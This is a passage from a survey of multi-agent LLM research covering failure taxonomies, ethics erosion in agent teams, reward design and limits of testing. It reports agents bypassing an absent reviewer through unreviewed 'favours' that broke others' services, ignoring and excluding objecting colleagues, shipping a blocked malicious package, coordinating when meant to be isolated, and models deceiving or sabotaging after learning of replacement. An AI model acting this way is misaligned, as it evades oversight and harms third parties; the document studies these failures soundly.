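| Permissions | The programmer may edit the game's files | Whether to edit them as a favour to another agent |
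| Message channels | The reviewer can write to the programmer | What the reviewer has to pass on |
| Stopping condition | "Finish when the reviewer approves" | What to do if the reviewer never answers |

Software can enforce the agents' permissions and communication channels. The rest of the specification depends on how each agent interprets its prompt, and agents with different prompts may fill in the same missing instruction differently.

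Stating a requirement more explicitly doesn't always make the agents meet it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to ChatDev for Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still produced one, along with some new errors.

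### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces, records of everything the agents wrote and did during a run, from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams, including ChatDev. The traces cover programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework and the benchmark.

To find out why, six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They started without a list of expected faults and read until further traces showed no new faults. Three of them then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is high, but it was measured on only 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection,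 and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. Each group's share below is the sum of the shares that the latest version of the paper gives for the modes in that group.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not noticing that the task is complete, disobeying the task description |
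| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

Some recent work, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still cites an older split of about 42%, 37% and 21%, based on about 200 traces.

One of the rarer failure modes is withholding information. In a simulation of everyday phone apps, a supervisor agent held the user's login details, while a separate agent operated each app. The agent for the phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins failed repeatedly and the task failed, although the two agents together had all the information they needed. This mode makes up less than 1% of the recorded failures, but it appeared almost only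 in runs that failed.

Incomplete verification is more common. ChatDev once delivered a chess program that had passed its review because the code compiled, though no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. The program crashed in use. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents looked only for superficial faults, such as leftover to-do comments, even though their prompts told them to be thorough.

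The groups don't match the distinction between specification failures and interaction failures. Disobeying the task description is counted as a specification failure, even though the agent is violating the specification. The failures between agents include cases where an agent acts against its own reasoning, which can also happen when it works alone. Without those cases, the share of failures between agents falls from 32% to about 19%. The list is therefore more useful for diagnosing a particular team than for estimating how much trouble interaction causes in general.

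### What better instructions fixed

Cemri and colleagues tried to improve ChatDev, which originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. When they rewrote the roles so that only senior agents could end a conversation and reviewers looked for unusual cases, it completed 11. When they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review was satisfied, it completed 13 of the 32. Both changes seem to have helped, although a difference of a few tasks could partly be luck.

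They also tested a team on 200 mathematics exercises, repeating the test six times. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that asked for the answer to be checked raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but splitting the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier had no statistically significant effect. With the newer GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy from 84% to about 89%, so a designer can't assume that a structure that helps one model will help another.

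Most of the traces came from models that are now outdated. Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone wouldn't remove these failures, and studies from 2026 support this for verification failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 failure modes to investigations by three newer models. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other mode. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

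*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, the later agents in a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents' criticism of one another weakened a correct minority view. These are individual cases. Neither study repeats the full count with current models, so the shares of the three groups may have changed.

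### One agent with the same budget

A designer should also ask whether the job needs a team. Cemri and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams often gained very little over a single agent, or over running one agent several times and keeping the best answer.

A team costs more to run than a single agent, so it should be compared with a single agent given repeated attempts. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. Five independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A team that costs as much as five attempts has to beat 92%, not 40%. In practice, a model tends to fail on the same tasks each time, so the attempts aren't independent and the team has a lower figure to beat. Repetition also helps much less when there is no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

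Heng found that a full team didn't significantly beat one fully informed agent, which supports the same conclusion. The clearest reason to use several agents is that one agent can't have all the information or all the permissions, perhaps because different companies hold them.

### Consultants who stop emailing a colleague

Some teams achieve more than a single agent, but in ways their designers may not want. Shen and colleagues built 12 tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, and found that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 followed Anthropic's principles less well than one copy did.

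Ten of the tasks are requests to an imaginary consultancy, and each request is based on a case that an American federal agency brought against a real company. In one, a regional bank asks how to increase its market share and profits. The real company was Countrywide Financial, which pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and faced a $335 million settlement. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns are all copies of one model and email each other. Language models graded the final proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's principles. Shen and colleagues call the second grade the ethics score.

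The other two tasks are for a software team. One is to recommend news articles that attract the most views, using data in which false stories are more popular. The other is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. The researchers could measure these results directly.

The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's. Scores run from 0 to 1.

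| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores on these tasks. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the teams' proposals as clearly less ethical.

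The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the proposal's effects on people. Agents with a broader view raised concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then left the objectors off later emails. In the news task, one agent designed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced method but approved this one without mentioning the conflict.

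None of this required any agent to have bad intentions. The client didn't add "and don't discriminate against borrowers" to the request, because most people would take that for granted. An agent that handles the whole request can supply the missing condition, but once a manager has split the request into jobs, the condition may not be part of any agent's job.

Adding a review step did not close the gap, and varying the size and structure of the consultancy across 90 versions had little effect. The size of the gap depends on the tasks, which make it impossible to do well on both scores. A team that searches harder for page views will find more false stories, so part of the lower ethics score comes from being better at the stated goal.

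### Favours while the reviewer is away

Agents can also cause harm by being too cooperative. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents, Alice and Bob, separate programming tasks in a shared collection of files. Each agent could edit only the files it owned. If Alice needed a change in one of Bob's files, she had to send it to a reviewer, who approved it if it wouldn't harm anybody else. After two practice tasks, the reviewer stopped responding for the remaining ten.

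Alice is now stuck, but Bob still has permission to edit his own file. Choudhury and colleagues call it a *favour* if he makes the change for her without review. Bob gets no reward and has no instruction to help. The specification doesn't cover what to do when the reviewer is absent.

The researchers ran 400 such sequences with four models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. At least one favour occurred in 58.8% of the sequences. In about half of the favours, Alice had written only to the reviewer, and Bob saw the message in the shared channel and acted on it. Bob explicitly refused in only 1.4% of tasks. In a version based on real software projects, favours occurred in 95% of sequences.

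Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, yet 43.7% of the favours on these tasks caused harm. Claude almost always found the safe alternative, with a harm rate of at most 1.4%, while Gemini's rate reached 75.2% in one condition.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several countermeasures, all with GPT-6 Luna. The upper half of the table covers a mixture of tasks, and the lower half covers only tasks with traps.

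| Countermeasure | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that caused harm | Tasks Alice completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, mixed tasks | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Tell agents to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Tell agents to edit only what their own task needs | 0% | – | 0% |
| Remove the shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| None, trap tasks only | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
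| Penalise harmful favours | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| List the edited files after something breaks | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83% |
| Identify the exact edit that broke it | 87% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

The rule about requests stopped Alice from asking Bob directly, but it didn't stop Bob from helping. Restricting what Bob could edit stopped him, but it also left all of Alice's work undone until the reviewer returned. That delay may be acceptable for a bank's payment system, but probably not for a shared calendar.

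Penalties and precise feedback led to about the same amount of harm overall. Multiplying the favour rate by the harm rate gives roughly 17 harmed tasks in 100 with the penalty and 18 with feedback about the exact edit, down from 34. But Alice completed 13 more tasks in 100 with the feedback. A better rule might allow a favour whenever an automatic check can show it is safe. Choudhury and colleagues proved that this rule would prevent harm if the check never wrongly approved a change, but they didn't test the rule. Few real projects have a check that good.

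Removing the channel sharply reduced favours, but keeping agents apart can be harder than designers expect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated.

### Agents that work for different owners

When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, neither should reveal everything it knows. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with separate owners and private information, using more than 2,500 runs over 488 scenarios, from legal work among colleagues to price negotiations between rivals. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with its own documents and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

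They sorted what went wrong into 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using the right colleague, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and respecting the owner's interests and the rules.

Whether an agent contacted a colleague depended mostly on how its task was worded. Agents usually asked for a document that a colleague held if the task named it, but otherwise they often contacted nobody, even though they could look up every colleague in a directory. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", when a colleague had the report and nobody had asked for it.

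The researchers also found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Only the surrounding software tested claims, for example by comparing two results and rejecting a mismatch. Cemri and colleagues saw similar verification failures in much older models. The risk is greater here because a rival's false claim may be deliberate.

Permissions also caused problems. In one software-release scenario, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but no software enforced the label, and the agent responsible for the release shipped the package anyway.

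A successful outcome can hide all this. In one dispute over an unreliable service, the two sides agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the result, but the seller's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. A designer can't rely on a general instruction such as "be open", because the agent should have withheld that information, even though it would be wrong to withhold evidence from a security investigation.

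Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labelling, and each model ran mainly in software designed for it. They therefore claim that these failures occur, but make no claim about how often they occur in each model.

### Employees without wages

Economists have long studied the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal can't easily observe and may want something different. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that supervising agents face this problem with their subordinates, and that people face it with language models.

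The information can be hidden in two ways. In *adverse selection*, the principal doesn't know what kind of agent it is choosing, like someone buying a used car from a seller who knows its faults. In *moral hazard*, the principal can't see what the agent does afterwards, such as how hard an employee works.

Their example of moral hazard is a gold mine. A hard-working miner finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth otherwise, while a lazy miner finds the larger amount with probability only 1/3. The owner can see how much gold is found but not how hard the miner works. With a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect at most $1,000. In their example, a $100 bonus for finding the larger amount makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

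Language-model teams have hidden information because a subordinate agent reads documents and produces reasoning that its supervisor never sees. The supervisor could ask for all of it, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

The argument that the agents have differing aims is weaker. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or sabotaged their work, often after the models learned that someone planned to replace them. These experiments show that aims can differ in some situations. But the phone agent gained nothing by keeping quiet about the username, and Bob helped Alice without any benefit to himself. Most of the failures in this section look more like the result of misunderstandings or misplaced helpfulness than of agents pursuing their own interests, as employees might.

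Rauba and colleagues anticipate the objection that economic models assume rational agents. They reply that developers train language models to optimise objectives, so the assumption may suit models better than people. Their reply is reasonable for the training objective, but a deployed agent may not pursue that objective consistently. They also admit it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be.

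They propose borrowing remedies such as audits, reputation systems and bonuses, but don't test any of them. Some restrict what agents can do, and others reward or punish them. The restrictions should also work on language-model agents because they don't depend on what an agent wants. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, for example, deceptive buyers lost to honest ones because the rules gave the win to the highest authorised bid. Heng's limit on command runs worked for the same reason once software enforced it.

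Rewards are harder to transfer, because an agent has no use for money. Developers can reward a model during training, but they then face the difficulties of designing a reward. They can also announce a penalty in the prompt. When Choudhury and colleagues did this, harmful favours became less common. The agents may have been trying to avoid losing points, or they may have inferred from the penalty that harm to other teams mattered. The second explanation is plausible, because the feedback worked about as well without a penalty.

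Another of their experiments suggests that instructions can matter more than incentives. When Bob had only four turns to finish his own task, he stopped doing favours, as an employee with a tight deadline might. When he was also told to help where possible, he did favours in 87% of tasks, still with only four turns, whereas an employee given that instruction would usually want to know what happens to the deadline.

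Reputation works on people because a good record brings them future jobs. An agent that remembers nothing from its last job has no such record to protect, although a designer can still track each model's record and stop using models that make false claims. Screening may work better for models than for people, because a designer can test a model on thousands of tasks before deploying copies of it, while an employer may have only an hour to interview a candidate. But screening fails if the model can detect trials and behaves differently after them, and testing copies one at a time misses failures caused by how they interact.

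When agents represent different companies, economic remedies can apply to the companies. A seller whose agent lies about stock may lose customers and have to pay compensation, which gives it a reason to test the agent properly or replace it. The buyer still has to discover the lie, and in these experiments the buyer's agent didn't check.

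## Correcting a rough goal through feedback

Designers often discover what a score, rule or prompt left out only when they watch the agents run. They can plan for this by treating the first specification as a draft. After training or instructing the agents, they observe what the agents do together, work out what went wrong, revise the specification and repeat the process. Waymo did this when it changed its cars' priorities around school buses.

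Researchers who automate the loop describe it as a search. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), the designer has a set of possible rewards and a learning algorithm that turns each reward r into a policy A(r). A *fitness function* F scores the finished policy, and the designer looks for the reward with the highest F(A(r)). F can be applied only once a policy exists. It may be a formula or a person who watches the policy at work and judges it. The designer can rewrite r after every round, but needs F to tell whether the new version is better.

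### Which agent to change

Qian and colleagues consider one agent. With several agents, F evaluates their joint behaviour, which doesn't show the designer which agent to change. This is the credit assignment problem again, but now the designer has to solve it by hand.

Suppose cars A and B both wait at the narrow passage and lose ten minutes in total, and an observer reports that they are too slow. Telling just one of them to enter, whether A or B, cuts the loss to one minute. But if each car has its own engineer and both engineers make this correction, the loss rises to 40 minutes. Each correction is right only if the other car still waits. With ten cars, the designer could change any of 1,023 different groups of cars.

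Changing one agent at a time is safer, but it can't reach every improvement. If a fleet follows "uphill goes first" and the designer would prefer "downhill goes first", switching a single car makes the result worse, so the whole fleet has to switch together.

Agents that are still learning also change even when no one revises their goal. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) point out in *The End of Reward Engineering* that a reward which produces cooperation early in training may produce defection later, because each agent's partners have changed. A correction may therefore take effect after the behaviour that prompted it has disappeared.

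### Learning from comparisons

A person who can't write a team score may still be able to watch two recordings and say which is better. The usual way to learn from such choices assumes that every step has a hidden reward. If these rewards add up to R₁ in the first recording and R₂ in the second, the judge prefers the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When two options have equal total rewards, the judge is equally likely to choose either. The judge has a 73% chance of choosing an option whose total is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if it is higher by 3. A program adjusts its estimate of the reward for each step to make the judge's actual choices as likely as possible, and the agents then train on that estimate.

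The learned reward depends on who is judging. *LEMUR* (2026) describes an experiment with one simulated running animal in which two of the paper's authors each compared 200 pairs of short clips in less than half an hour. Training on the first judge's choices produced long, bounding strides, while training on the second's produced a low crouch that covered less ground. Both judges knew the task well, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Passengers, cyclists and firefighters who judged recordings of a robotaxi fleet would probably disagree more.

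### Why recordings of good play are not enough

Showing the judge only skilled teams can leave a learner unable to find a Nash equilibrium, however many recordings it has, even though skilled teams are what the designer wants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Their proof uses two small games in which Row chooses up or down and wants a high number, while Column chooses left or right and wants a low one.

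| Row | Column | Result in game 1 | Result in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Down | Left | 0 | 1 |
| Down | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, Row does better with up whatever Column does, and Column does better with left, so up-left is the equilibrium. In game 2, the equilibrium is down-right. Suppose the recordings contain only up-left and down-right. They include the equilibrium of both games, but both outcomes are worth 0.5 in either game, so every comparison is equally likely to favor either one and a learner can't tell which game it is in.

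Guessing doesn't help much. The distance from equilibrium can be measured by adding up what each player could gain by switching alone, a total that is zero at an equilibrium. If a learner settles on up-left, the total is 0 in game 1 but 1 in game 2, where each player could gain 0.5. For any pair of policies, the totals for the two games add up to 1, so the total is at least 0.5 in one of them.

One recording of up-right would settle the question, because Row prefers up-right to up-left in game 1 and has the opposite preference in game 2. Zhang and colleagues call the general condition *unilateral coverage*, which means that the data must include the equilibrium and everything that can happen when one agent departs from it while the others keep following it. They proved that this is enough to find an approximate equilibrium, although the algorithm in the proof takes too much computation to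 use. The condition requires far less than complete data. Ten robots with five moves each have nearly ten million joint actions in a single step, but only 40 of them differ from a given joint action in a single robot's move.

The proof resembles an earlier one for data with visible rewards. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) showed that a learner may be unable to find the equilibrium if the data leaves out even one deviation. In their example, the learner knows three of the four results, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the equilibrium depends on whether the fourth is 0 or 1.

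These proofs apply only when the agents are opponents. If two agents share one reward and one designer controls both, a cautious learner can repeat a joint behaviour that the recordings show to be good, but the agents have to copy it together. Suppose car A goes first in half of the recordings from the narrow passage and car B in the other half. If each car separately learns to enter half the time, the average delay is 6.5 minutes per car, compared with half a minute in the recordings.

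Zhang and colleagues nonetheless found that cooperative teams also need recordings of poor play. They trained teams on fixed sets of recordings and varied only the mixture of recordings in each set. In one task, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. In the other, Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver food in a simulated kitchen. Higher scores are better.

| Recordings used | Landmarks | Kitchen |
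|---|---|---|
| Only expert teams | −29.0 | 3.4 |
| ¾ expert teams, ¼ random play | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| ½ expert teams, ¼ teams with one weaker agent, ¼ random play | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Equal parts of all of these and of weak teams | −18.9 | 238.9 |

The learner gains little from comparing two expert runs, because both are good. Adding random play was enough to fix this in the landmark task. In the kitchen task, the big improvement came with adding runs by teams with one weaker agent, which presumably show what each cook contributes. The mix of runs hardly mattered in a simpler task, and in a chasing game that demands precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

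In the experiments, a program, not human judges, made the comparisons from the true score, using the formula above. People would be less consistent. The paper also warns that a reward learned from experts can reflect their habits. If good teams always open with the same moves, the program may reward the opening instead of the result. The kitchen agents scored zero, even with the most varied recordings, unless they were also penalised for straying from recorded behaviour, so a team trained this way can't safely go far beyond that behaviour.

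### Fresh recordings and smaller questions

More recent methods relax some of these limits. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) keeps collecting recordings while it trains teams of language-model agents. In each round, it pairs recordings of the current team with recordings of another, such as an earlier version, and learns from which did better. New recordings matter because untrained language models may cooperate little or not at all in the first ones.

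Feedback can also cover only part of the team. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives each agent feedback comparing two recordings of its neighbourhood, meaning the agents within a set number of links in a network. This narrows down where a fault lies, provided the designer has drawn the network correctly. If robots in different rooms charge on the same circuit, but the designer links only robots in the same room, each local recording looks fine even when their combined load trips the circuit. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) uses separate preferences for each agent.

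People giving feedback also make mistakes, and some may mislead on purpose. *M3HF* (2025) uses feedback of mixed quality from several phases of training. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies learning when some of the comparisons are corrupted. Its strongest assumption is that the data is varied enough to learn how the world responds to actions, and that paired recordings differ enough to reveal the reward.

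### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can do much of the revising. It reads a description of the task, writes a reward as a short program, and improves the program based on how agents trained with it behave. With several agents, the generated rewards can lead them to compete over a proxy for the goal at the expense of coordination. Urgun and Gungor (2026) call this risk *incentive drift* in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. For example, a cook who earns points for holding ingredients may hoard them while the other cook's pot stays empty.

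Their method keeps the team reward, 20 points for each delivered soup, and adds the program's output for each agent, multiplied by a fixed weight. It runs as follows:

1. The language model writes four reward programs from the task description and a summary of earlier attempts.
2. Software rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or produce unlimited values, and gives the model a few chances to repair errors.
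3. For each remaining program, a new pair of agents trains from scratch for a fixed, short time.
4. The researchers score each pair by the team reward alone, without the added points.
5. The language model receives the scores and three diagnostics, and writes four more programs. The best-scoring program wins.

The first diagnostic is how unequally the program divides extra points between the agents. If one receives 30 extra points and the other 10, the imbalance is 20/40, or 0.5. The second is whether the agents tend to receive extra points at the same moments, and the third is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

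Overcooked comes in several layouts, and the researchers ran the method on four. The table gives average team points per episode.

| Kitchen | Team reward only | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were proportionally largest where the cooks depend most on each other. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so they have to pass items across it. Urgun and Gungor also report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose "nearly 12-fold", from 0.15 to 7.65, but that would be a 51-fold increase. At 20 points per soup, the starting score of 13 implies 0.65 deliveries, so 0.15 is probably a misprint.

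The baseline was easy to beat because its agents received no reward until they delivered a soup. The comparison shows that extra rewards help, but not that these particular rewards are better than ones a competent engineer would have written. The reported spread covers only repeated test episodes, so results might vary more across repeated searches.

The diagnostics alone can't rule out incentive drift. If a program rewards both cars for entering the narrow passage, they receive equal points at the same moments, so the imbalance is zero and the timing matches perfectly even though the cars meet nose to nose. The main safeguard is step 4, because a program that sets agents against each other should lower the team's score and lose.

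### A reward that has to work somewhere new

A reward chosen for its results in one kitchen may work only there. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model develop one reward program for a family of scenarios, then froze the program and tested it on scenarios hidden from the model during development.

The model, gpt-6.1-sol, could inspect the simulator's code, training logs and recordings, write scripts to analyse them, and test drafts in up to two training runs per session. It produced six programs for each family, in three rounds of two. The program with the largest average improvement over the simulator's default reward across three development scenarios was then selected by a fixed formula, without using the model's opinion of its work. For each concealed scenario, agents were trained from scratch on the frozen program ten times, with different random starts.

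Two examples from development show how this diagnosis works. In one kitchen, the model found that the cooks had never used the second pot in eight recorded episodes. It rewrote the reward to account for demand, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a battle game called SMAX, agents trained on the model's first draft of the reward for one scenario won 22 of 256 fights. After examining missed chances to fire, the model removed a penalty for each unit's own death, kept a reward for preserving the group and revised several other terms. The next agents won 238. Removing the penalty seems to have corrected incentive drift, since a unit that loses points for dying has a reason to let others fight, but the model changed too many terms at once to be sure.

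The hidden scenarios were two kitchens and two SMAX battles. For the battles, Urgun also tested two simpler searches. One gave the model only standard reports, and the other had it refine the previous best reward using standard feedback, in the style of the earlier system Eureka.

| Concealed scenario | Default reward | Standard reports | Eureka style | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, score relative to default | 100% | – | – | 158% |
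| Counter Circuit, score relative to default | 100% | – | – | 153% |
| 10 marines against 11, fights won | 27% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| 10 against 10, random units, fights won | 75% | 77% | 71% | 84% |

This is a stronger test than the earlier one, and the default reward here already included points for intermediate steps. The Eureka-style reward did worse than the default in the last row, so a generated reward can do well during development and still fail to transfer. GARDEN's advantage over the other searches is less certain because it made 155 requests to the language model while they made 18, and each search ran only once.

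The concealment wasn't complete either. Urgun had examined one of the two concealed battles in pilot runs. The kitchens are also standard public layouts, so the language model's training data may have included them. Su and colleagues raise this risk about such benchmarks in general.

### Whether reward engineering is ending

Su and colleagues argue that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, and that designers will instead describe what they want in ordinary language. Language models will then turn those descriptions into rewards and revise them as the agents change. Their main evidence is Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 robotics tasks and outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of them. They acknowledge that there were few direct demonstrations with several agents, and propose five experiments but report no results.

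The Overcooked and SMAX results supply some of the missing evidence and support part of the thesis. A frozen program that helps in an unfamiliar kitchen saves an engineer from starting again. But in both studies, the language model wrote hints for a goal the benchmark had already set, which was worth 20 points for a soup in Overcooked and 1 for a won battle in SMAX. Neither search could have chosen the best candidate without those scores.

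A robotaxi company has no such number. If it selected rewards by completed trips, the search would find a reward that produces many trips, and could discard one that keeps cars out of an ambulance's way. The company would still have to decide how many trips to give up to keep a street clear.

Language models could also act as the judge. Su and colleagues describe a system called CARD, in which a model compares recorded behaviour with a description of the task. The description then has to specify the whole goal, and they admit that even "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. Numbers are also hard to avoid. In one of their proposed experiments, the agents' goal changes halfway through training from speed to "safety is now paramount", which they define as 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Someone had to choose those weights,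 and many people would take "paramount" to mean that safety should count for more than 0.7.

A strong argument for stating goals in plain language is that it makes oversight easier. A manager can understand and object to "minimise delivery time while avoiding collisions" more easily than twenty lines of code. However, the agents train on the code, and the sentence the manager approved may not match it.

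### Alignment as a continuing process

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that alignment in systems of many agents has to be a continuing social process. They argue that these systems never reach the point the designer has been working toward so far, where the reward is good enough to need no more correction.

In their example, agents for a charity, two national governments and a logistics company negotiate routes and airspace to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government favours its own citizens, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents must deliver the aid, respect these differing preferences and meet general standards such as protecting life and avoiding bias. Meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee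 meeting the others.

The argument for a continuing process is that preferences change, and agents learn from each other and adapt. Carichon and colleagues cite research on human groups in which members conform to a dominant member and reach irrational or unjust decisions together. Suppose the logistics agent finds one country's roads cheaper to use and the other agents learn to go along with it. Aid gradually shifts towards that country although no one has changed a goal, and a check on the first day would have missed the shift.

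It is a position paper, so it offers reasons to expect such drift but no measurements. Its proposed standard is also rough. Agents should complete their task without compromising human well-being or the balance of people's preferences and values. Where they can't satisfy everyone, the paper recommends Pareto-optimal outcomes. But sending every crate to one country can be Pareto-optimal, since any other division takes crates away from that country. The parties therefore still have to agree on the measures for choosing among such outcomes. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) could help them see where they disagree, because it scores misalignment separately for different problem areas, but so far only simulations support it.

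One objection to continual revision is that a goal adjusted to match behaviour no longer tests that behaviour. For example, a fleet operator might promise never to have more than 20 cars stopped in traffic at once. If 60 cars stop one evening, the operator could decide that 20 was unrealistic and raise the limit to 75. The fleet would then meet its goal even though nothing on the street had improved.

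Some revisions are still legitimate. When the yard vehicle wore a track into the grass, its owner learned something about what they wanted, and forbidding tracks made the goal stricter about the behaviour that prompted the revision. Relaxing a limit can also be right if the old limit was a guess. The operator could make legitimate revisions easier to identify by scoring both the old and the new fleet against both the old and the new goal. If the new fleet does better only under the new goal, the improvement may come entirely from changing the goal.

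GARDEN suggests a way to combine revision with a real test. The language model could change the reward as often as its budget allowed until testing began, but it could never change the measure of success. A fleet operator could likewise revise its goals between software versions, then freeze them and record the date before testing each version. Once the designer has seen the result of a concealed scenario and revised the reward in response, that scenario has become part of development, and the next version needs a new one.

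## What can be shown before deployment

A designer who freezes a goal and then tests a system on concealed scenarios still has to decide how much a good result proves. According to one sceptical argument, it proves rather little when many agents are involved:

1. What the designer wants, such as clear streets, is a property of the agents' joint behaviour.
2. Joint behaviour depends on who the other agents are, how many there are and what has already happened between them, and much of this is missing from a laboratory.
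3. Tests cover only a few of the possible combinations.
4. Releasing the system changes how everyone else behaves.
5. So a designer can refute a specification by testing, in the sense of showing that the system violates it, but can't establish that the system meets it.

The claim about joint behaviour applies to fleet-level goals, but not to everything a designer wants. For example, whether a car stops at a red light depends mostly on the car. A designer can also guarantee some joint properties without knowing anything about the agents. Heng's software limited a team to twenty command runs by refusing the twenty-first. The claim matters most for goals that no single component can enforce.

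Akbir's *Why multi-agent safety is important* gives two reasons why laboratory testing is not enough. The real world may contain agents that weren't available during training, including smarter ones, and agents can form feedback loops that are hard to simulate in advance, as the pricing programs on Amazon did. Certifying a fleet of self-driving cars differs from certifying a bridge because a rival fleet may well change its cars' policies in response to yours. Engineers certify bridges for conditions that no laboratory reproduces, but the wind doesn't change in response to a stronger bridge.

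How much a pre-deployment test leaves out depends on who controls the agents. The owner of a closed warehouse can include every robot that will work there, but a robotaxi company can't include everyone who uses the city's roads.

### Two thousand teams

Suppose there are ten types of agent, and a team can be any five agents, including several of the same type. That makes 2,002 possible teams (14!/(5! × 9!)). Testing each team in 20 scenarios takes 40,040 cases. If it also matters which type of agent fills each role, there are 100,000 arrangements and two million cases.

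One clean run per case isn't much evidence if failures happen only sometimes. If a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after 300 clean runs, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

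Testing all 40,040 cases 300 times each takes about 12 million runs. At a minute per run, that would take almost 23 years on one computer but just over eight days on a thousand. For simulated agents of known types, testing every combination is therefore feasible with enough computers.

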